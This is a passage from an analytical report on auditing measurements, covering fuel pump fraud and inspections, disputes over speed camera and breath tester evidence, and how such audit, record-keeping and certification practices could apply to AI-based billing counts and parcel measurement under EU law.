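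Not all of the 756 instruments gave short measure. At six stations in San Luis Potosí, Profeco stopped 18 instruments for reasons that included gaps in the log, a faulty battery, visible defects, and software that didn't match the declared version. Earlier in the operation, Energy Magazine listed the most frequent faults as short measure, discrepancies in electronic records, and displays that didn't keep the reading for 80 seconds after a power cut. These findings are useful because few authorities report software problems. But Profeco doesn't give a number for each fault, and Vocero's report doesn't describe how the agencies chose the stations.

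Brazil's fuel regulator, ANP, checks fuel quality and paperwork as well as quantity. According to its *Boletim Anual de Fiscalização 2025*, 30% of its 16,050 inspections led to an infraction notice. Only 2.0% of the irregularities were short quantity, compared with 25.2% for fuel that didn't meet the specification. Another 12.9% were for missing or faulty equipment, which includes malfunctioning pumps. In July 2026, *Procon-RJ encontrou irregularidades em quase metade dos postos de gasolina fiscalizados* (Villela, 2026) reported that Rio de Janeiro's state consumer agency had found irregularities at almost half of the stations it had inspected that year.

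ANP's breakdown suggests that fewer than half of Brazil's pumps cheat, despite the Rio headline, because a station can commit an irregularity by failing to produce a document.

### How the choice of stations affects the failure rate

ANP's figure rose to 30% from 27% the year before. The regulator attributes the increase to better targeting, having carried out 7.4% fewer inspections and aimed them at businesses with stronger signs of wrongdoing. A targeted sample overstates the general rate, and better targeting increases the overstatement.

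ANP compares its inspection results with a separate fuel-quality monitoring programme to tell better targeting from more wrongdoing. In 2025, 5.3% of the petrol and ethanol samples taken by its inspectors had too much methanol, up from 4.9%, while methanol levels in the monitoring programme stayed stable. ANP concluded that its inspectors had become better at finding adulterated fuel, not that there was more of it. Any authority that inspects on suspicion could also keep an untargeted sample to make this comparison.

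Drivers' complaints can be a poor guide to which stations give short measure. Mexican drivers can report a station through an app called Litro por Litro. According to Energy Magazine, Profeco dealt with 289 complaints in one week in February, made 240 visits and found short measure at 12 stations. The magazine also reported that 403 complaints in one week in April led to 387 visits, which found short measure at only two stations, though two others refused the check. Most drivers can judge only by the fuel gauge and the bill, so their suspicions are often wrong. Police in the Indian city of Lucknow did far better in 2017, when they had specific information about 11 stations.

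| Inspection | How the stations were chosen | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | Fixed intervals | 3% of retail petroleum devices failed |
| Wisconsin, 2025 | Probably mostly routine | 1.5% of pumps failed |
| Mexico, one week in April | Complaints | Short measure at 0.5% of visits |
| Mexico, one week in February | Complaints | Short measure at 5% of visits |
| ANP, 2025 | Signs of wrongdoing | Infractions of any kind at 30% of inspections |
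| Lucknow, 2017 | Specific information | Altered electronics at 9 of 11 stations |

Some rows count pumps and others count stations, which makes a large difference. If 0.4% of pumps give short measure and a station has 12 of them, the chance that at least one is short is

1 − 0.996¹² = 4.7%

provided the faults are independent. An inspector visiting 12-pump stations at random in Wisconsin would therefore find short measure at about one in 21, nearly the same rate as Profeco found in its February week of complaints. The two countries' error limits may differ, and dishonest stations often alter several pumps at once, so this is only a rough comparison. It does mean that a rate per station can't be set beside a rate per pump.

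None of these authorities separates software faults from wear in its totals. A pump that reads 1% high is counted as inaccurate whether the cause is a worn part or a wrong parameter. Nobody can therefore use the totals to estimate how often software updates go wrong, which is what a regulator of AI measurements would most like to know. An inspector could record the cause with little extra work whenever a technician repairs the device.

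### Uttar Pradesh, 2017

Low failure rates in routine inspections can also hide fraud. After customers complained about certain stations in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the head of police passed the case to an elite unit, the Special Task Force, NDTV reported. The unit raided 11 stations in Lucknow and found electronic chips at nine of them that made pumps deliver less fuel than they displayed, according to Business Standard's *All Petrol Stations in Uttar Pradesh to be re-assessed* (2017). Police arrested 23 people, including nine station owners, nine managers and an electrician. One official estimated that each station was taking more than 50,000 rupees a day from its customers.

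The state government then ordered officials to monitor about 6,600 stations daily and make surprise checks, as Millennium Post's *6,600 UP petrol pumps to be monitored daily* (2017) reported. Officials were to seal any machine with altered electronics but leave the rest of the station open. The oil companies, which supply the stations and license their dealers, ended the contracts of dealers in proven cases.

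Rajya Sabha's *Tampering of meters at petrol pumps* (2018), a minister's answer in the upper house of India's parliament, gives the number of dealerships that the companies terminated for tampering:

| Year (April to March) | Uttar Pradesh | Maharashtra | All India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2016–17 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 2017–18 | 108 | 32 | 164 |
| April–June 2018 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The 108 dealerships were about 1.6% of the stations in Uttar Pradesh. It is possible that the fraud spread suddenly in 2017, but it seems much more likely that inspectors had been missing it. An answer in the lower house, Lok Sabha's *Under-measurement/Adulteration of Petrol* (2018), puts the companies' inspections in the state at 70,704 between April 2015 and September 2018. If these were spread evenly, the companies made about 40,000 inspections in the two years before the raids and terminated four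 dealerships for tampering. Many of the inspections were probably checks on fuel quality, in which nobody measured a delivery or opened a pump, so this isn't the success rate of a proper test. It is still a warning against reading "few cases found" as "few cases". (The two answers differ slightly on the total for Uttar Pradesh, 112 in one and 111 in the other.)

Stations can also give the full amount to customers who are able to check it and less to the rest. In a similar case at 33 stations in southern India, people who filled bottles and cans got the full amount, according to The News Minute's *33 petrol pumps in Telugu states use e-chips to give less fuel*. Inspectors who test pumps with a measuring can are even easier to recognize, so they may get the full amount too.

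It is hard to say whether the remedy worked. Uttar Pradesh had no terminations for tampering in the spring of 2018, but three months is a short time, and the number would also fall if officials stopped looking. The longer-term remedy was to automate stations so that they send their data to the oil company. *Irregularities at retail outlets of various OMCs* (Rajya Sabha, 2025) reports that the companies had automated 80,471 of their 84,882 stations by the end of 2024. In principle, this lets a company compare the litres sold with the drop in the underground tank. If the pumps showed 10,000 litres and the tank lost only 9,500, some customers received less fuel than they paid for, even if every pump passed its last inspection. The report counts terminations for all kinds of malpractice together, so it doesn't show whether short delivery became rarer.

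### Brazil's signed readings

Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, was penalising about 20,000 cases of pump fraud a year, according to an undated report in J1 Diário, and electronic fraud was difficult to prove. Inmetro responded by requiring pumps that let customers check for tampering. The part of the pump that converts the flow of fuel into electrical pulses digitally signs the reading, and the customer's phone checks the signature. If somebody changes the reading on its way to the display, the signature no longer matches.

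*APP do Consumidor* (Vianna, 2022), a presentation by Inmetro's director of legal metrology, describes how the app receives the signed reading after each fill and can send a customer's complaint to the department that supervises instruments. This should produce much better complaints than the Mexican app does, because drivers would be reporting a failed check rather than a hunch.

The new pumps are arriving slowly. The state agency Semadesc announced that all pumps made in Brazil from July 2022 would have the signature, but that owners would have to replace pumps already in use only if somebody proved fraud or the pump wore out. O Taboanense's *Bombas de combustíveis terão certificação digital a partir de dezembro* reported that owners would have up to 15 years to replace a pump, depending on its age. Under a November 2023 amendment, Inmetro allows pumps made up to 2004 to pass periodic verification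 until 2029 without being adapted. Inmetro hoped that drivers would look for the new pumps and push stations to switch sooner. São Paulo's inspectorate now lists stations with these pumps online to help drivers find them, according to Visão Oeste's *Plataforma do Ipem-SP ajuda consumidores a encontrar postos com bombas antifraude* (2026).

Fraud has continued. In 2025 Inmetro set up a national programme of 80 specialists to fight electronic fraud. They visited more than 100 stations in several states and seized about 195 items they suspected had been used for fraud. In November 2026, São Paulo's inspectors tested 20 nozzles at two stations in Osasco. Visão Oeste reported that all six nozzles at one of the stations failed, with a foreign object in the pump and 2.057 litres missing from every 20 litres displayed. That shortfall was about 20 times what US rules allow for a pump in use.

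These cases don't show that signed readings fail, because they may involve older pumps without signatures, which can stay in service for years. Judging whether signing works would require Inmetro to publish separate failure rates for old and new pumps from the same routine inspections. Even with a perfect signature, inspectors would still need to check the meter's accuracy. The signature protects the reading only after the sensor has produced it, so a worn meter would sign a wrong reading and the signature would still be valid.

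### Undisclosed reference cases for AI measurements

A system can perform better in an announced test than in normal use, as Volkswagen's cars did. Testers can avoid this problem with an undisclosed reference case, a case whose correct result they already know and which they send through the live system like any other.

The parcel camera is easy to check this way. A consumer authority could measure 60 parcels, including some foam-filled bags in shiny film, and send them from ordinary accounts at different depots. It would measure them again on arrival, to exclude any that got crushed on the way, and compare the lengths with those on the invoice. The carrier wouldn't need to cooperate or know about the test. At €12 a parcel, postage would cost €720. The test works only if the invoice states the measured dimensions, since a price band such as "up to 60 cm" would hide most errors. Requiring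 invoices to show the measured dimensions would therefore help inspectors as much as senders.

For the resolution count, testers would pose as customers. One might ask to change a delivery address, and the deployer could then look in its own system to see whether the address had changed. Suppose an auditor stages 200 conversations, half of which end with the problem solved. The vendor bills 97 of the 100 solved cases and 12 of the 100 unsolved ones. If a normal month has 6,000 solved and 4,000 unsolved conversations, these rates would produce

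- 12% × 4,000 = 480 wrong charges
- 3% × 6,000 = 180 missed resolutions

The deployer would overpay for 300 cases, or $297 at 99 cents each. With only 100 unsolved test cases, the number of wrong charges could be from about 220 to 740. The calculation also holds only if the staged conversations are as hard to judge as real ones, which is doubtful because testers tend to write clearly and have one problem at a time.

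The correct result is defined by the contract. If a tester gets a useless answer and leaves without replying, that is a resolution under Fin's definition, so charging for it isn't a counting error. The auditor should report such cases separately because they show how much the agreed measurand differs from the number of problems solved.

A deployer's own staff could run these tests using only the customer chat and the list of billed conversations. But the deployer gains from a low count and could write cases designed to make the system err. It would be better for an independent auditor to write the cases, record the expected results, and give both parties a hash of them before the bill arrives. The hash would later prove that nobody had changed the cases or the expected results.

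The test cases should also look like normal traffic. Questions adapted from old conversations and sent over several weeks from accounts with a purchase history are less conspicuous than questions from 200 new customers in one afternoon. The contract should allow such tests and provide for a refund of the charges.

### Re-reading past cases

Staged cases can't replace a random sample of real ones. The auditor must draw that sample personally from the complete list of conversations for the period, billed and unbilled, because a vendor could pick the ones its system labeled most accurately. The auditor also needs the full text of each conversation, the label the system gave it, and a record of the software version that produced the label. With that record, the auditor could separate software faults from other causes of error, which the pump statistics don't do.

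Customers' conversations contain personal data, so most vendors won't send them to an outsider. The auditor could read them on the deployer's premises, or the deployer could remove names and addresses first. An authority with a legal right of access would have fewer problems, but no authority has that right for such counts today.

Old images from the parcel camera are a weaker source. A person can look at an image and see that the network mistook a reflection for an edge. But if somebody has moved the camera closer to the belt, measuring any image taken since then will reproduce the error. Staff therefore have to measure some parcels by hand before those parcels leave the depot.

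The automated petrol stations suggest another check, comparing the count with a record the vendor doesn't control. A deployer could look up what percentage of customers with a "resolved" conversation called about the same problem within a week. If 9% did in June and 15% in July, with the same products and the same kind of customer, the standard for "resolved" has probably loosened. This check costs little because it uses records the deployer already has. It can't show which charges were wrong, so it is mainly useful for deciding when to pay for an audit.

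### Publishing failure rates

Wisconsin's two rates would suit AI measurements well. Suppose an auditor re-reads 1,000 random conversations and finds 25 wrong charges and 15 missed resolutions. The vendor's count would be right in 96.0% of conversations, and right or in the deployer's favour in 97.5%. A deployer comparing two vendors would also want to know how the auditor chose the conversations, which definition of a resolution applied, and how the rates differed between languages or kinds of problem. The share of deployers with a seriously wrong bill should also be published, because a rate per conversation doesn't show how many deployers are affected, just as a rate per pump doesn't show how many stations have a bad one.

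| Check | Who could run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed parcels | Authority, consumer group or large sender | A customer account and invoices that show dimensions |
| Undisclosed conversations | Independent auditor or deployer | The customer chat and the list of billed cases |
| Re-reading random past cases | Independent auditor or authority | All cases with their text or images, labels and software versions |
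| Comparison with other records | Deployer | Its own telephone, email and order records |
| Published failure rates | Authority or industry body | Audit results from every vendor, in the same form |

A vendor is unlikely to publish a bad result voluntarily, so somebody has to require it. Canada's division of labour could work here. Private auditors would do the checks at the vendors' expense, and an authority would approve the auditors, decide how often checks happen, publish the results and repeat a few audits itself. The repeat audits matter because an auditor that depends on a vendor for its income has a reason to be lenient.

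Auditing AI measurements only at fixed intervals would not be enough. A petrol pump wears slowly, so last year's inspection result is still useful, but a vendor can replace the model behind a count overnight. Audits should therefore follow every significant change to the system, with some unannounced checks in between.

An inspectorate would also need the power to work remotely, since inspectors can't visit a count that runs on a cloud server as they would a fuel pump. According to MyParliament's *Bill S-3* (2026), a bill before Canada's parliament would let inspectors of trade devices and utility meters verify compliance remotely and test devices by sampling. Both powers would be useful for an AI measurement, provided the law also gave inspectors access to the vendor's records.

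## Disputed readings and access to the evidence

A driver who contests a speeding fine disputes a single reading, not the failure rate of many instruments. Nobody can measure the car's speed at that moment again, so the driver's chance of success depends on what the camera recorded, who may see that record, and what the court assumes if the evidence is missing.

### When courts presume that a reading is correct

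In *2 BvR 1167/20* (2023), the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, summarised how German courts treat speed cameras. The courts regularly accept an approved camera as a "standardised measurement procedure", whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should give the same result. If the camera had a valid verification and the operator followed the manual and the terms of the approval, the trial court doesn't have to examine how the camera works. It subtracts a tolerance from the reading, and its judgment only has to state the procedure, the speed after the subtraction and the tolerance.

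A driver can rebut this presumption with concrete signs of a malfunction, but not with a general claim that the camera was wrong. *Lv 7/17* (2019), a judgment of the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland, lists signs that courts accept, including an implausible speed, several vehicles in the measurement at once, and a breach of the operating instructions. A driver may find these in the photo or the paperwork, but a fault in the camera's calculation would often leave no trace in either.

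### A speed camera that kept no raw data

The Saarland case began in June 2016, when a camera in the town of Friedrichsthal recorded a car at 27 km/h over the limit, after the tolerance was deducted. The driver was fined €100. The camera, a Traffistar S 350 made by Jenoptik, sends out laser pulses and calculates the speed from the car's changing distance. It can measure one car's speed over 100 times, and it produces a reading only if the measurements are consistent. It then discards the individual measurements. An expert hired by the driver reported that he couldn't check the speed even approximately from the data that remained. The courts refused to commission an expert report because the driver had not named a specific error.

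Earlier software stored the position and time of the first and last measuring points, which experts sometimes used to estimate the speed. PTB, the national metrology institute that had approved the camera, considered such estimates useless because they were much less accurate than the reading. A software update kept the positions but removed the times, which made the readings harder to challenge.

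At the hearing, PTB's expert said that 21,121 measurements at the institute's reference sites had confirmed that the camera stayed within its error limits. PTB also argued that recalculating a speed from stored points would only check the software's arithmetic, which the approval had already covered. Two other experts disagreed, saying that approval tests can't cover interference nobody has thought of yet and that raw data might show it, for example through an unusually large number of rejected measurements. An expert could also use data from several measurements to model the camera and check whether a reading was plausible, without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm.

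In July 2019 the court set the conviction aside. It accepted the presumption, which is a matter of federal law, and didn't doubt that PTB had tested the camera carefully. But it held that a fair trial includes the chance to look for reasons for doubt, and that a driver who objects to missing raw data needs no further reason. The court pointed out that nobody would destroy a blood sample straight after the analysis just because such analyses are usually right. A later test of the camera was no substitute for the missing data, since nobody could recreate the traffic and weather of that afternoon.

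PTB and the court considered different uses of the data. PTB was right that two stored points can't give a more accurate speed than the camera's own reading. The court only needed the full data to be able to reveal a gross error, and two of the three experts said the data could do so.

The judgment binds only courts in Saarland. The Senat von Berlin, the city's government, reported in *Arbeiten die Berliner Geschwindigkeitsmessgeräte rechtssicher* that the judgment affected two fixed cameras and six vehicles there, and that all would soon be back in use. The higher regional court in Cologne considered the Saarland requirements excessive, according to *VerfGH 17/20.VB-1* (2025), a decision of the Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court. That decision concerned an €80 fine based on the same type of camera. After five years, the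 constitutional court dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the camera should have kept its data.

### Access to data outside the case file

In a German speeding case, the court file usually contains only what the court needs to apply the presumption. The authority may hold much more, such as the complete data file for the measurement or the readings of other cars from the same session. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the complaint of an accused driver who had asked for such information. It held that a fair trial can require access to what the authority holds, even if the trial court doesn't need it. In *Scope of the right of access to the files*, the traffic lawyer Fromm (2021) calls the decision extremely significant for people accused of such offences.

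The right has limits. The driver has to specify the information, which must be connected with the alleged offence and recognisably relevant to the defence. Other interests can outweigh it, including those of third parties. The authorities and lower courts decide case by case, and the results have varied:

- In *Beschluss v. 19.12.2022* (2022), AG Würzburg, a local court in Bavaria, followed the 2020 ruling on releasing the whole series of measurements, against many earlier decisions by higher courts.
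- A local court in Bremen required access to the manual, the case's data file with its key, and the software version, but not to the whole series or the raw data, according to Oberlandesgericht Bremen.
- In January 2023 the Verfassungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg set aside a conviction for driving 44 km/h over the limit because the driver had been refused documents and data.
- In a case before the Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg, an expert needed a password and a digital token to open the data file. It contained only five of 112 measuring points, too few to check the reading. The court dismissed the complaint.

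The Brandenburg case concerned whether a right of access to existing evidence includes a duty to create or keep it. A Leivtec XV3 camera had measured a driver at 22 km/h over the limit, and he argued that authorities should use only cameras that keep raw data. In 2023 the Bundesverfassungsgericht did not accept the case for decision, holding that he had not adequately explained why the right should include such a duty. It left open whether a better argument could succeed.

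The driver told the court that tests after his conviction had found errors in this camera type. Finding them had taken great effort, and experts believed raw data would have revealed them sooner. This is the best practical argument for keeping the data, though the court didn't examine it. Earlier in the case, the federal prosecutor had objected that "raw data" has no generally accepted definition. This objection is fair. A camera filters and converts its sensor signals several times before it calculates a speed, so a rule on keeping data would have to specify which stage's data to keep.

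None of these rulings concerned a learned model. If a traffic camera used one, the 2020 ruling would probably help a driver get any image the camera had stored, but it wouldn't require the authority to choose a camera that stores images.

### Examining a breath tester's source code

Defendants got more access in the American state of New Jersey. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided whether its results could be used as evidence. Before that ruling, a retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the device reliable under certain conditions. The court then sent the case back to him under a 2007 order in *State v. Chun*, so that the defendants could have the source code examined at their own expense.

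The examination found few errors, but one was serious. The device normally takes two breath samples, and a third if the first two results differ too much. With three samples, a programming error called a buffer overflow could make the final result wrong. The printed report still gave the correct infrared and electrochemical measurements for each sample, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every such case. The examination also found that a function for detecting catastrophic errors had been switched off. The court wanted it back on, although there was no evidence that switching it off had produced a wrong report.

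The court dismissed the remaining criticisms of the code as matters of style or theory, and held that the device was reliable enough if the state met several conditions:

- Only the manufacturer can change the software.
- Each report shows the software version.
- The public and the state bar association get detailed notice of revisions.
- The defence gets twelve documents about the device and its operator.
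- Technicians recalibrate the device every six months instead of once a year.

The source code revealed the error, but the intermediate measurements made it possible to correct individual results. If the Traffistar had a similar fault, a code review might find it, but nobody could work out which drivers were wrongly fined.

In 2013 lawyers for the defendants argued that the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court upheld the device again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). A larger problem then emerged with calibration rather than the code. Prosecutors charged a police sergeant with skipping a temperature check when he calibrated the devices and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Breath samples from 20,667 people were affected, according to New Jersey Courts. The court ruled in November 2018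 that results from devices calibrated without a traceable thermometer were inadmissible. By then, more than 13,000 of the cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019). The court was still dealing with the consequences in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

The state later introduced a successor, the Alcotest 9510, and asked for a similar ruling on it. In May 2023 the court paused some of the cases that relied on the new device. Most of the disputes that followed were about who should pay for the defendant's experts, without whom a right to examine the software is of little use. The court refused to make the state pay, and the defendant eventually withdrew her challenge. The Supreme Court of New Jersey then ended the proceedings in its *Notice and Order* (2025) without deciding whether the device was reliable.

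### Is the presumption justified?

The main argument for the presumption is cost. If an expert report costs €1,000, commissioning one for each of 50,000 speeding fines of €100 would cost €50 million, to check fines worth €5 million. The Bundesverfassungsgericht considers simpler proceedings acceptable for such offences because they are common and the fines are not criminal punishments. The presumption also makes decisions more consistent, since judges would otherwise have to form their own views of the same camera.

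Prior testing is a further argument, and its strength can be estimated. If 21,121 measurements all stay within the limits, the formula for sampling a production lot gives 95% confidence that fewer than one reading in about 7,000 falls outside them. This holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of real traffic, which the experts in Saarland disputed.

Even a rate that low is less reassuring for the people who are fined. If a camera measures a million cars and 20,000 of them are speeding, up to 142 readings could be wrong. In the worst case, each wrong reading leads to a fine for a driver who kept to the limit, and about 0.7% of all fines are wrong. That is about 50 times the error rate for all readings, because the roughly 980,000 drivers correctly measured within the limit are included in the total number of readings but not in the number of fines.

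Under the presumption, the accused also needs evidence that the instrument may have deleted. Buyers who suspect a scale can usually weigh the goods again elsewhere, but drivers can't repeat the drive or retest the breath sample. Approval can miss faults, as it did with electricity meters connected to dimmed lamps. Verfassungsblog's *Rechtsstaat sticht Software* (2019), a commentary on the Saarland case, argues that software used to prove guilt must be traceable in the individual case.

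The presumption is a reasonable starting point if the instrument keeps enough data to rebut it. Storing the data costs far less than commissioning experts for every case, and most people would never ask for an expert. Keeping the data matters more for a learned model, because approval tests provide weaker evidence about how it handles inputs they didn't include.

### What D 31 requires of a stored reading

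OIML requires a stored or transmitted reading to include all the data needed for later legal use. The sample record described earlier identifies the measurement, the instrument, the time and the place. Software that displays or processes the record must first check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. If the check fails, the software could discard the record or mark it unusable.

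At the normal risk level, a checksum with a secret start value is one accepted method. The sending and receiving programs both know the secret, so either could have produced the record, which makes the checksum poor evidence in a dispute between the two sides. In OIML's example for a raised risk level, the instrument signs each record, much as a manufacturer signs a software update. A security module in the instrument generates the keys and never releases the private one. The instrument displays a short fingerprint of its public key, which an official can note at verification, so a forger can't substitute another key.

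Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, so the signer can't later deny having made the record.

Numbering records consecutively makes it possible to detect that a whole record is missing, which a signature doesn't reveal. If records 3,216 and 3,218 exist, somebody has lost or deleted 3,217. Deleting the most recent records would leave no gap, so in OIML's cloud example the instrument itself keeps the latest number. It also retrieves stored records at random to check them, and notifies both the user and the customer if any are missing. If the connection to the cloud fails, the instrument stores new records locally and stops measuring when that space is full.

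The rules on how long to keep data are looser. An instrument may delete a result once the transaction is settled or a legally controlled printer has printed it, although national law may be stricter. A component may delete its intermediate data once the next component confirms that it has finished its work. But if the data behind a result are legally relevant, the instrument must store them automatically with the result. OIML lets the committee for each kind of instrument decide which data to store. D 31 is therefore compatible both with cameras that delete their raw data and with those that keep them. A committee could end the argument for new models by specifying which data to keep.

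### The record behind one billed case

No court has to presume that a vendor's count of resolved cases is correct, because no authority has approved the system. In practice, though, the deployer may be in the same position as the driver, since the vendor sends a bill and the deployer has to find a reason to dispute it. A contract can make this fairer by requiring a record of each case.

| Item | What the record should contain | A dispute it would help to settle |
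|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation exactly as the model received it, and any retrieved documents | The software cut off the customer's last message |
| Output | The model's full answer and score, before other software turned them into a charge | The model answered "unclear", but the system billed the case |
| Model identification | The exact version, and a hash of the weights if the vendor has them | The supplier had replaced the model |
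| Prompt | The full text, or a hash that points to a stored copy | The vendor had loosened the definition of "resolved" |
| Settings | The threshold, waiting period, randomness setting and software version | The score was 0.78 and the threshold 0.80 |
| Time | When the customer last wrote and when the system decided, from a synchronised clock | The system didn't wait the full 72 hours |
| Number and signature | A consecutive number and the vendor's digital signature | Somebody changed or removed the record |

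At 20 kilobytes per conversation, the records for 10,000 conversations take up 200 MB a month. The vendor has to store each version of the prompt only once. It should number every conversation, including those it doesn't bill, so that the deployer can compare the total with its own chat log.

A fuel pump's owner can't get at the private key in the sealed instrument, but the vendor controls its own servers. It could alter an old record and sign it again. To prevent this, each record can include a hash of the one before it:

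*h*ₙ = H(recordₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. If the vendor sends the deployer the latest hash every evening, changing record 3,000 later would change every hash after it, and the last one would no longer match the deployer's copy. This doesn't prevent the vendor from recording something false in the first place, but it would have to do so before it knew which cases the deployer would dispute.

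The vendor should keep the records of such a transaction until the deadline for disputing the bill has passed, and longer for cases already in dispute. Payment of the monthly bill is too early to treat the transaction as settled, because a customer who returns in a later billing period can cancel a charge. The contract could then provide that a charge is presumed correct if its record is complete and canceled if it is not. Few deployers would dispute a single 99-cent charge, but the records would let them examine 300 similar charges together.

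The conversation is equivalent to the camera's raw data but much easier to use. Anyone who knows the contract can read a chat and judge whether the customer's problem was solved, while checking laser measurements takes a specialist with a model of the camera.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The vendor might offer to run the disputed case through the model again. The result could differ from the original even if nobody has done anything wrong:

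- A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If it calls a doubtful conversation "resolved" 70% of the time, a single rerun contradicts that label 30% of the time.
- Turning off the randomness doesn't remove every difference. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. A busy server may group its calculations differently each time, which can tip a close decision.
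- The supplier may have retired the model. Stored weights would solve this, but a vendor that rents its model doesn't have them.
- The input may have changed, because somebody has edited a help article or the customer has written again.

Repeated runs are more informative than a single one. If 20 reruns with the recorded input and settings never produce the billed label, the model very probably gives that label less than 14% of the time (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). The vendor should then explain the original result. If the labels are split 11 to 9, the model's output can't really settle the case, and a person should decide it.

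PTB's objection to recalculating speeds applies here too. Getting the same label again shows that the record is probably genuine and the software did what it normally does. But the model can make the same mistake 20 times, so somebody else has to read the conversation to determine whether the customer's problem was solved.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The deployer can usually see its own customers' conversations. Privacy becomes a problem when an outside expert has to read them, or when the deployer wants to compare its disputed cases with those of other deployers. Drivers who ask for a camera's whole series of measurements raise a similar problem, since the series includes other people's cars. Removing names and addresses protects customers but changes the input, so a rerun on the edited text doesn't exactly repeat the original run. The expert should read the edited version, and the vendor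 should use the original for reruns.

Encryption can also prevent people from reading data they have a right to access. In a 2023 case before the Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen, a driver complained that he had not received the raw data he was entitled to, and argued that the 2020 ruling required the authority to supply them unencrypted. A contract should therefore require the vendor to deliver the records in a readable format, along with any decryption keys.

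The vendor may want to keep its prompt and threshold secret from competitors and deployers. A deployer that knew the prompt counts a customer's "thanks" as confirmation could redesign its chat window so that customers rarely write it. An independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement could read the prompt, compare its hash with the one in the record, and tell both sides only whether the prompt matches the contract's definition. The vendor and the deployer should agree in advance how to split the expert's fee, or their dispute could end as the one over the Alcotest 9510 did.

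## Which certification regime fits which AI measurement

A good record helps a deployer dispute a bill after it arrives. The law determines whether an outsider checks the system before it sends any bills, and European law treats the parcel camera and the resolution count very differently.

### The European list of instruments

The Measuring Instruments Directive applies only to the kinds of instrument it lists. In March 2026 the EU extended the list from ten kinds to twelve, adding measuring systems for electric vehicle chargers and compressed gas dispensers. The amended list still includes water, gas and electricity meters, taximeters and dimensional measuring instruments (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/32/EU*, 2026).

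The parcel camera is a dimensional measuring instrument, so the directive covers it, although each member state decides whether charging for freight requires a controlled instrument. The directive's list includes nothing like the resolution count. Adding an entry would not be enough to cover it, because the directive controls instruments that a manufacturer places on the market, and a count that runs on a vendor's servers is a service.

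The list also changes slowly. The Commission proposed the amendment in 2024, and Parliament adopted its position on 10 February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the Measuring Instruments Directive* (2026). Member states must apply the new rules 30 months after the amendment enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest. Chargers that meet only national rules can go on sale for four years after the amendment enters into force, and some existing certificates can stay valid for up to 12. The European Union concedes in the recitals that the directive's technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years, and calls for a general revision.

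The Commission had already asked for evidence on whether to revise both measuring directives, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on measuring instruments and non-automatic weighing instruments directives* (2025). It also planned to replace the general framework for EU product law, which the measuring directives follow. According to the European Parliament (2026), the Commission expected to adopt its proposal for this in the third quarter of 2026. In June, Ashton (2026) wrote in *European product act* that it was still unclear whether the plan would lead to one law or several.

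### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs third-party assessment under a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III. Thiel points out that Annex I omits both measuring directives, and finds only two areas in Annex III where controlled instruments are in use.

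One high-risk area is critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heat and water. But the Act covers only safety components in that area, and a meter that records consumption isn't one. The other is law enforcement, whose listed uses include lie detectors, profiling, and evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Thiel argues that measuring functions don't fit any of these uses, and that legal metrology deals with administrative offences. His second argument is weaker for breath testers, since he acknowledges that national law decides when a reading points to a crime. A breath tester produces evidence rather than evaluating it, but a separate model that judged whether a breath test was reliable enough for a prosecution might well be high-risk.

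The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, strengthens Thiel's conclusion. Under the amendment, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model in a gas meter that closes a valve when it detects a leak would therefore probably be a safety component, while one that only corrects the reading would not.

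The amendment also excludes products that need third-party assessment only because of risks other than those to health and safety. Even if the EU added the measuring directive to Annex I, the parcel camera would probably not become high-risk by that route, because its assessment is about fair measurement.

| AI measurement | Measuring Instruments Directive | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
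| Parcel camera | Covered | No |
| Electricity meter with a learned model | Covered | No, unless the model is a safety component |
| Speed camera with a learned model | Not listed, left to national law | No, on Thiel's reading |
| Resolution count | Not listed | No |

The AI Act gives the vendor of a customer-service agent one duty, which is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious. This duty doesn't affect how the vendor counts resolutions. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover the supply of a system for use, so they can include software that a vendor hosts. The Act could therefore apply to the count, but it regulates risks other than inaccurate measurement. The measuring directive addresses that risk but doesn't cover hosted services.

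An instrument can come under both laws if it contains a second AI module with a listed purpose. Thiel's example is a module that uses readings to help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Two notified bodies might then issue two certificates and, in the worst case, examine the same things twice. Thiel recommends separating the module from the measuring software so that each has to meet only one set of rules. The 2026 amendment lets an assessment body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only for laws listed in Annex I, Section A, and the measuring directive is not listed there.

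The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring AI accuracy, in cooperation with metrology bodies. This could eventually produce useful tests, but it sets no limit on billing errors. OIML's group on AI is also at an early stage. *Guidance on AI and legal metrology* (2026) gives its main objectives as providing terminology, addressing regulation, standards and risks, and encouraging training and collaboration, and does not include test procedures among them.

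### Four regimes
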